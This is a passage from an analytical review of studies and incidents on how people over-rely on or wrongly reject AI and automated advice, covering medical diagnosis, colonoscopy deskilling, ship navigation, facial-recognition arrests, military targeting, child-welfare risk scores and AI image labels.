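#### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. About two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model that made its own mistakes. The model was very accurate on about half of the images but had substantial error rates on the rest, partly because many of those came from sources it had not been trained on.

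Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level of tumour cells needed for a common kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 aided assessments, an expert crossed that line to agree with the AI. The expert corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38. They therefore report an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), and note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

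This rate is much lower than the mammography figures partly because the denominator includes every assessment, even those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been wrong and the expert initially right in, say, 150 of the 560 assessments (150 is an invented number), the 38 reversals would be 25% of the cases in which a reversal was possible.

Judged by reversals, the AI seems to have done slightly more harm than good, with 38 correct answers lost and 29 gained. But the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. The two measures can differ because an estimate can move much closer to the truth without crossing 25%, or cross it with a very small change. A clinician who needs to know whether a sample is suitable for sequencing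 may care more about which side of 25% the estimate falls on.

The experiment also had no group that repeated the task without AI. Experts estimating the same image two weeks apart won't always give the same number, and some estimates would have crossed the 25% cutoff even without AI. The 38 reversals and the 29 corrections therefore probably both include some that the AI did not cause.

Time pressure did not make reversals more frequent, as there were 19 with the countdown and 19 without, but it seemed to make them worse. The average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without.

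#### A diagnostic assistant that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows most clearly why a baseline matters. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. The researchers drew the cases from a set of 40 that they had chosen to be difficult. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, it also listened, but the physician could not see its suggestions.

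When the AI assistant's leading suggestion was wrong and visible, physicians made the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). When it was wrong but hidden, they made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40.4%). Physicians would apparently have made many of these mistakes without seeing the suggestion, so the 56.9% cannot all be attributed to the AI. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +36.8, so it could be due to chance.

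Overall, the physicians did better with the assistant. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was right in 75% of the consultations with visible suggestions, compared with 65% of those without. For the first diagnosis alone, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. The published counts make it possible to split those first diagnoses according to whether the AI was right:

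| Correct first diagnoses | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| AI wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| All consultations | 61 of 120 (51%) | 79 of 140 (56%) |

The middle row comes from subtracting the top row from the totals, which assumes that every correct first diagnosis in the top row matched the AI's suggestion. On these figures, seeing the AI's suggestions raised the physicians' accuracy by about 18 percentage points when the suggestions were right and lowered it by about 18 when they were wrong. The assistant helped overall because it was right in almost two-thirds of cases. Since the gain and loss were about equal, an assistant that was wrong more often than right would have made the physicians less accurate.

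The assistant helped physicians most on the hardest cases, and they did slightly worse with it on the easiest. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that unaided physicians in the same experiment had got wrong. If those physicians got a case wrong by bad luck, it would be counted as hard, and the assistant would seem to have helped even if it hadn't.

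The comparison may also make the assistant look better than it is. Physicians in both conditions had to work without reference books or search engines, which most would have in a real clinic. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the researchers' listed affiliations.

### An AI that gets worse

In all of these experiments, the AI was about as reliable at the end of testing as at the start. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a tool deteriorates during use. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors.

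The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had set its recommendations by hand, in four blocks of ten recordings. The recommendations were right for 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also showed a picture of the sound wave from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

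Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half first had to classify the recording and rate their confidence, and could then revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Requiring an initial answer is a form of cognitive forcing, a step in the workflow that makes people think for themselves. It also gave the researchers an unaided baseline for that half.

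Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last three blocks they were more accurate than the AI, so they caught some of its errors, but they were less accurate than participants had been before seeing any recommendation. Unaided accuracy did not change significantly over the four blocks, so tiredness and harder recordings are unlikely to explain the decline.

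In the first block, participants would have done better to accept every recommendation, because the AI was right 90% of the time and they were right 81% of the time. In the later blocks they would have done better to ignore it, but they had no reliable way to tell when to switch. After the experiment, only 12.5% mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly whether it had changed.

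The last block directly measures the recovery rate, because all of its advice was wrong. Participants who saw the recommendation first recovered in 65% of cases, and those who answered first recovered in 52%. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have been right 50% of the time.

#### Why answering first did not help

Schlicker and colleagues expected cognitive forcing to help people resist bad advice, but in the last block the group that used it scored 12.5 points lower. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that difference is only about 1.7 standard errors and could easily be chance. Across all four blocks, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experiment is better evidence that cognitive forcing failed to help than that it did harm.

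The researchers tentatively suggest that a drop in confidence may explain the failure. As the AI's recommendations became worse, participants who answered first grew less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a system they have heard is 96% accurate may reasonably wonder whether the mistakes are their own. Nobody told participants which answers were right, so they could not find out.

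The decline in the experiment was also steeper than most real ones are likely to be. A drop from 90% right to always wrong within 40 cases ought to be easier to notice than a loss of a few percentage points over a year, unless it happened too fast for people to learn. The mismatched pictures also make the last block harder to interpret, although people who answered before seeing the recommendation saw the same pictures again afterwards, and their answers still got worse.

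### When correcting an error takes extra work

In a much larger experiment outside medicine, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people let errors through to save effort. For *Bias in the Loop*, they recruited 2,784 people online and showed each of them ten tables from company reports. With each table came a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants had to say whether it was correct. Half only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to find the right one and type it in.

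People who had to type in a correction marked fewer values as wrong, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. These effects roughly cancelled out. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work therefore increased over-reliance without making decisions less accurate overall, although a study that measured only missed errors would have reported harm.

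The kind of error mattered much more than the extra work. People caught 82% of misprinted numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong row or column. They caught 31% of the errors that required applying the accounting rules, even though the rules were on the screen throughout. This suggests that many people missed errors because they didn't understand the task well enough, and that urging them to be more vigilant would not have fixed that. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect.

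The experiment also tested the effect of first impressions. The first three values were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no clear difference to how they treated the remaining seven. That is surprising if people base their trust on a tool's record, but three values may be too few to change anyone's mind.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who already had a more favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. No group extracted values without suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions were worth having.

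### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu have objected that these effects may have little to do with automation, because wrong information of any kind misleads doctors, including a colleague's wrong suggestion. If so, calling the effect automation bias wrongly attributes an ordinary feature of human judgement to the software.

The experiments above show that wrong advice from a machine misleads people, but they don't show whether wrong advice from a person would mislead them less. A direct test would give people the same wrong advice and tell some of them that it came from an AI and others that it came from a colleague. None of these experiments did that.

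Rosbach and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from an experiment in which experts, when making a final estimate, gave the AI's number nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate (coefficients of 0.44 and 0.55). They cite research in which people typically move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice. Two other studies they cite found a shift of about 45% for advice from algorithms and about 54% for general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI. People may therefore give more weight to advice from machines than to advice from other people.

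But these numbers come from different people doing different tasks, and the advice may have deserved different weights. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards the advice is generally rational when an adviser is well-intentioned and independent. By that standard, people give too little weight to human advice and roughly the right amount to the AI's. Experts in the pathology experiment still moved towards the AI's estimates when they were poor, though less than when they were good.

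The objection is a good reason to be careful about causes, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the harm is real. A missed cancer harms the patient just as much even if a colleague could have caused the same mistake. People can also over-rely on machines without trusting them more than they trust each other.

Experiments on wrong advice need a realistic baseline. In the Swedish breast screening programme, for example, two people normally read each mammogram. If a hospital there replaces one of them with an AI, a fair experiment would compare the errors that get through with one human reader and an AI to those that get through with two human readers, because colleagues also make mistakes. Unlike a single colleague, however, a faulty model can give the same wrong advice to everyone who uses it.

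### Rejecting advice that is right

People also lose much of the benefit of good advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done far better if they had adopted its answers.

Those scores don't show why they did not. Some physicians may have read the right answer and rejected it, which is under-reliance. Others may have gotten a worse answer from GPT-4 because they asked too narrow a question or left out an important detail. These two problems would need different remedies.

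Other experiments measured the response to correct advice more directly. When the top suggestion from the diagnostic assistant in Madrid was correct, the physician's first diagnosis differed from it in 16 of 89 consultations (18%). In the heart-sound experiment, participants were about nine percentage points less accurate than the AI when it was working well. In the emissions experiment, one of the AI's values was correct only under a technical rule about how companies count emissions from the electricity they buy, and just 21% of people accepted it.

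Rosbach and colleagues concluded that their pathologists were reluctant to accept any suggestion, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment. Such reluctance protects people from bad advice but also makes them more likely to reject good advice. Which effect is larger depends on how often the tool is right.

Suppose a hypothetical sceptic misses 30% of a tool's errors and wrongly rejects 20% of its correct output, while a hypothetical truster misses 40% of the errors and rejects only 10% of the correct output. In the emissions experiment, four of the last seven values were wrong. With a tool that poor, the sceptic would make mistakes in about 26% of cases and the truster in about 27%. If the tool were wrong only 5% of the time, those rates would be about 21% and 12%.

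Sceptical people were more accurate in Beck and colleagues' experiment, but they were using an unusually bad tool. The same scepticism could make people less accurate with a better tool. Most of these experiments planted many errors, which tends to make distrust look more helpful than it would be in ordinary use.

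## What happens in real use?

Those experiments lasted hours or weeks, too short to show whether people lose ability after months with a tool. The best evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI detection software marks possible growths on the live video. Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards or die of it.

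### Polish doctors before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. A trial at the centres turned the software on or off by date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, while doctors got used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

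| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

If the software caused the whole fall, these centres would have done better without it. Doctors found adenomas in 28% of examinations before it arrived and in about 24% afterwards, counting those done with and without AI. That would be a real-world example of the fourth claim, that poor decisions become more frequent overall.

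But the last row of the table is also a reason to doubt that explanation. In a randomised trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the Polish doctors from 28% to about 34%, but they reached only 25% with the software on. Something seems to have lowered detection both on days with the software and on days without it. Doctors may have become less careful in their searches generally, but a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern.

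Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. In many trials, doctors switch between working with AI and without it. If using AI makes them worse at working without it, the baseline in those trials is artificially low.

The study also gives little sign that doctors missed more of the dangerous growths. They found advanced adenomas at almost the same rate before and after (0.062 and 0.063 per examination), and six cancers before and eight after. There were too few cases to rule out a serious drop in detection.

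### Other explanations for the fall

The doctors' workload changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture. The researchers did not know why doctors had referred more than a third of the patients.

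Chance variation between doctors could also have contributed. The two centres with the highest detection rates before AI had the largest falls, as one would expect if some of their earlier success was luck. The detection rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The women did about a quarter of the later examinations without AI but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall in detection. Budzyń and colleagues warn against reading much into results for individual doctors, because many did few examinations.

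### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may still have been able to recognise adenomas but searched for them less thoroughly. Practice would help if they had lost skill, but reduced effort might return to normal as soon as they knew that no software was going to help.

According to Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*, Osmani doubted that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months and thought they might have behaved differently when AI was unavailable. Budzyń and colleagues also focus mostly on effort, suggesting that people who get used to the software's help become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. This is evidence that doctors search less with the software, but it doesn't show that the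 habit carries over to examinations without it.

The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Shorter inspections would have suggested less effort. Bainbridge's prediction that unused skill fades may still be right over longer periods.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, proposed that doctors may redirect their attention when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. A doctor who leaves some of the spotting to AI might take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel. They argue that this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. It is a reasonable possibility, but they go too far in saying that the Polish study shows it happening, because the study did not measure any improvement elsewhere. In a reply printed with the letter,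 the Polish researchers described their own work as "hypothesis-generating".

### Evidence since the Polish study

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*) studied what happened after doctors stopped using AI. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

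| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after AI than before. The apparent improvement among less experienced doctors comes mostly from a change in who did the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates. Once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03).

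For the experienced doctors, who are more comparable to those in Poland, the odds ratio was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely in this group. However, their detection did not improve while they had AI. Some of them may have paid little attention to it, and so would have had little reason to get worse when it was removed. The Norwegian measure would also miss a decline in finding adenomas smaller than 5 mm.

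Pedersen and colleagues think both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Any harm might then disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit reduced effort better than lost skill. The Polish situation may still be more relevant to a hospital that uses AI routinely, since its doctors would work without AI only when the system was down or a room lacked it.

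Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied that situation for three years at one Japanese centre with AI in half its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, while those with lower rates stayed about the same. The doctors also gained three years of experience, which could have hidden some harm from AI.

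Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each. It attributes the gap instead to unmeasured differences between patients, since the cancers averaged about 2 cm across and doctors would probably not need software to see them.

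The percentages in this exchange, 1.8% invasive cancer without AI and 0.7% with it, make the gap look larger than it is. Without AI, 31 of 2,356 patients had invasive cancer, which is 1.3%. The percentages appear to be shares of all the growths found, and finding more small growths with AI lowers the share that are cancers. Measured against the number of patients, the gap is still almost twofold, or about 2.2 standard errors. It deserves a follow-up, because the usual measure, the adenoma detection rate, could rise even if the tool caused doctors to miss cancers.

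A much larger American study found no such gap. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 randomly selected veterans' facilities that received AI with 97 that had not yet received it. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where it wasn't. Cancer detection did not differ significantly between the groups, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

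The American figures cover every examination at a facility after it introduced AI, whether or not the doctor turned the AI on. They therefore include any harm from doctors searching less carefully when it was off, and the overall effect on detection was still positive. The study did not separately test how well doctors performed without AI, and Dominitz and colleagues say the risk of lost skill remains undetermined. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, a quarter worried about relying on the software too much.

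Together, these studies suggest that a few months of using AI is unlikely to cause a large, lasting loss of skill. They don't rule out a smaller loss, a temporary drop in effort, or harm over many years. None followed doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI from the start and so had no earlier skill to fall back on.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Accident investigations can show in detail how people come to ignore evidence that a tool is wrong. In June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (1997) published its investigation as *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*.

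Less than an hour after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without correcting for wind or current. It sounded a brief alarm and displayed "DR", for dead reckoning, in small letters, but it kept sending positions to the autopilot, which treated them as valid. The bridge display therefore showed the ship on course while it drifted about 17 miles off. The fault went unnoticed for well over the 24 hours that Lee and See mention.

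The officers had other ways to find their position. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working on the bridge, but they plotted the GPS positions without regularly comparing them with Loran-C. As the ship approached the coast, the chief officer saw an object on radar where he expected a buoy and took it for that buoy, although it was a different one. The second officer did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts later reported lights and shallow water that did not fit the planned route.

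The officers' failure to compare the two systems fits complacency. Their handling of the buoys is closer to automation bias, because they explained away or set aside evidence that contradicted the display. Investigators blamed the officers' over-reliance on automation, but also their training, the company's procedures and the design of the bridge system. An autopilot that recognised the change to dead reckoning could have warned the crew much more clearly.

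### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

Police who use facial recognition usually have more time than a ship's crew to check the results. The software compares a picture from a crime scene with a database of photographs and ranks the most similar faces. It can return a list of lookalikes even when the offender isn't in the database.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Hill, 2020) reported that facial recognition software had matched a blurry still from a security video to his driving licence photograph. The document containing the match was labelled as only a lead that did not justify an arrest. Detectives showed a line-up including the photograph to a security contractor, who picked out Williams but had only watched the same video. The detectives did not ask where Williams had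 been at the time of the theft.

The line-up mostly repeated the software's comparison, though it looked like independent confirmation. Software that searches for lookalikes tends to find people whom a witness could also mistake for the offender. An alibi, a fingerprint or a phone record would have been a better test, because its accuracy doesn't depend on whether two faces look alike. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to make arrests based solely on facial recognition, or on a line-up that follows directly from it.

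In *Arrested by AI*, a *Washington Post* investigation, MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025) identified eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed facial recognition matches. They concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of the suspects by doing basic work such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos. They also found that 15 police departments had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence.

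These cases are strong evidence that a warning on the output is not enough to make people check. They can't show whether facial recognition increases wrongful arrests overall. For that, we would need to know how often its matches were right and how many innocent people the police would have arrested based only on an eyewitness identification.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The role of AI is much less clear in the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. It was the deadliest reported strike of the US-Israeli war on Iran, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) puts the number of children killed at about 120. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press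 reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored.

Palantir disputes that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026).

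The US military began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted the results. In September, Iran's state broadcaster published *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (Press TV, 2026), which attributed its account to officials involved in the inquiry and reported that US officials knew within hours that their military was responsible. Iran was a party to the war, so its state media are a weak source for what an American inquiry found. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

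Without those findings, nobody outside the inquiry can say what Maven showed about the building, or what the people who approved the strike saw. The reported warnings would be the contrary evidence, but the public record does not show who received them. If the intelligence was already out of date when it entered the system, officers using the same records without AI could have chosen the same target.

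The campaign's speed is a reason to take the concern about over-reliance seriously. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. But many teams may have worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone had to check the school.

### Call workers who overrode faulty scores

People in real jobs sometimes resist wrong advice quite well. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses government records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. The tool labeled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

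The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown scores that were too low or too high. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers were good at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the worker saw. Of the families they investigated in the 11 to 15 range, investigators opened a case or provided services for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers' decisions therefore didn't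 merely match what a corrected algorithm would have shown.

Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, and 57% of those that should not have had it. Nobody can say how many of those investigations the label caused, because nobody knows what the workers would have done with the same cases unaided.

The tool did influence them. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The total share of cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. The share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%, which suggests they were choosing cases better, though other things may have changed over the same period.

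#### What allowed them to override it

De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several features of the job. Workers heard the details of each call, which the score did not take into account. They could also open the county's records, which still had the correct values for information the tool had read as zero. They had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The county expected them to treat the score as one consideration among several, and they could overrule even a mandatory label if a supervisor agreed.

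The researchers could not test which of these mattered most. Access to other evidence can't be the whole explanation, since the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a working Loran-C receiver and Detroit's detectives could have asked for an alibi. One difference is that call workers got the other evidence from calls they had to listen to anyway, while the ship's officers would have needed to make a separate check that seemed unnecessary.

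The workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. If they formed their own view of a family from the call and the records, they would have investigated more of the high-risk families even when the tool scored them too low. In that case, their independent judgement protected them from the tool's errors, rather than an ability to spot those errors. People hired after the tool arrived may lack this protection, because they may never have learned to judge a case without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues also raise this question.

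### What field evidence leaves out

Accident reports don't include the accidents that a tool prevented. As an invented example, suppose ships would run aground 50 times a year without automated navigation and 10 times with it. If over-reliance contributed to eight of those 10, investigators would correctly find it in 80% of groundings, even though the automation prevented 40 a year.

Reports also leave out errors that nobody discovers. Williams could show that police had the wrong man, but a doctor who misses an adenoma because the software did not mark it may never find out. The Allegheny County fault became useful evidence only because the county found it, disclosed it and could recalculate the scores. Known cases can therefore understate a tool's harm as well as its benefits.

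Before-and-after studies include routine successes as well as failures, but without random assignment they can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. The Polish centres adopted AI software within weeks of the suspension of a national screening programme. Because the suspension affected the whole country, comparing them with similar centres that did not adopt AI would have helped.

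Randomised trials in real services are possible. In a Swedish breast screening trial described by Sánchez, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two human readers, the standard method. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

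This result is consistent with the low recovery rates in the earlier mammography experiment, since the AI may make far fewer errors in real screening. The trial measured the combined performance of radiologists and AI, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would read mammograms without the AI after several years of using it.

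## Do AI labels and content credentials make readers err more often?

Researchers have mostly tested AI labels and Content Credentials in online experiments rather than in real use. Many of these experiments measure belief or trust, which can rise or fall without people getting better at telling true from false. Testing whether labels cause more mistakes overall requires both true and false claims, with both AI images and photographs, and a comparison group that sees no labels. The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which included the false post about Sean Combs's mansion, had all of these.

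### True and false claims, with and without labels

The survey ran in April 2025 with 1,354 participants, about half from the United States and half from the European Union. They all saw the same 24 posts. Each post paired either a photograph or an AI image with either a true or a false claim, with six posts for each combination. Participants said whether they believed each claim and how confident they were.

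The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. The control group saw no labels. In the labelling group, every AI image had "AI-Generated" written in the corner. In the mislabelling group, two of the six posts of each kind were mislabelled, so four AI images had no label and four photographs had one.

The results mostly fit the explanation that people treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and a missing label as a sign that it was true. They fit less well with the idea that labels made people think harder about every post, or at least the labelled ones, and so judge them more accurately. The table gives approximate shares of correct answers for a typical participant and post, calculated from the odds ratios in the published analysis. The right-hand column combines the labelling and mislabelling groups.

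| | No labels | Labels in use |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 84% | 86% |
| False claim, photograph | 72% | 68% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 39% |
| True claim, photograph | 35% | 36% |

The first three differences are statistically significant, while the last could easily be due to chance. Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but they also made people more likely to believe false claims with photographs and to reject true claims with AI images.

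For false claims overall, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. The overall loss came mainly from true claims with AI images, which were the least realistic posts. The researchers could not find enough real examples of these, so they took false posts with AI images and rewrote the captions to make them true. They note that most news organisations do not yet illustrate stories with realistic AI images.

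### How large was the loss?

To compare the groups overall, the researchers used sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone can tell true claims from false ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

H is the hit rate, the share of true claims that a person believes. FA is the false alarm rate, the share of false claims that they believe. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 31% becomes about −0.5. Someone who believes 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones therefore has a d′ of about 1. Someone who believes the same share of both has a d′ of 0, whether that share is high or low. This makes d′ more informative than a measure of belief alone, because a person can't raise it by doubting everything.

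Participants were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels (average d′ = 0.41) than without them (0.47), but the evidence for this difference is fairly weak (p = .046). Given how sceptical participants were on average, these scores correspond to believing about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and about 40% and 25% with them, or roughly one extra mistake per 100 posts. The evidence that labels changed which posts people got wrong is much stronger (p < .001).

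The result also depends on the mix of posts. Half of the labelled posts and half of the unlabelled ones were false, so the label gave no information about whether a claim was true, and relying on it could not have improved people's judgement overall. Relying on it might help on a platform where AI images accompany false claims more often than photographs do.

The instructions may have encouraged that habit. The researchers asked participants to identify false claims and told the two groups with labels that the platform labels images that might be AI-generated. Some participants may have assumed the labels were there to help with the task. People scrolling through a real feed might pay less attention to labels but also spend less time thinking about the claims.

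Participants were equally confident with and without labels. Of those who saw labels, 58% thought the labels had influenced their answers at least a little, and 75.7% wanted them on real social networks. Demand for labels is therefore weak evidence that they help people judge claims.

### Missing and wrong labels

People were slightly more likely to believe a false claim when the AI image with it had no label. They rejected 82.1% of these claims, compared with 84.9% when the image was labelled. The mislabelling group also believed more true claims with AI images than the labelling group, because some of those images were missing the label that would have made people doubt the claim. Wrongly labelled photographs made no clear difference, but each person saw only four of them.

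The labelling and mislabelling groups did not differ significantly in d′, but labelling errors could still be harmful. In both groups, six of the 12 labelled posts were false, so moving some labels from AI images to photographs did not make the label a worse guide to whether a post was true. The same errors would make it a worse guide on a platform where AI images are false more often than photographs.

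Participants could hardly tell whether the labelling was faulty. In the mislabelling group, 72% said they had noticed AI images without labels, but so did 67.3% of the labelling group, where every AI image was labelled. The question may have prompted some of these answers. As in the heart-sound experiment, people had no feedback to help them judge the tool.

A label may also affect people before they consciously judge the image. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. Each face had a correct label, a wrong label or no label. Brain responses varied with the label but did not differ clearly between real and AI-generated faces. People also took more, shorter glances at labelled faces. The sample was small, and the experiment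 didn't test whether labels made people's judgements less accurate. The results are some evidence that people may not be able to correct for a wrong label just by looking harder at the picture.

### Why a missing label is reassuring

In 2020, Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand reported a similar problem with fact-checking, which they called the implied truth effect. Attaching warnings to some false headlines made people think the headlines without warnings were more accurate. Readers seem to assume that a headline without a warning has passed a fact-check, when fact-checkers may never have looked at it. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, the effect persists even when researchers explain to participants how the labelling works.

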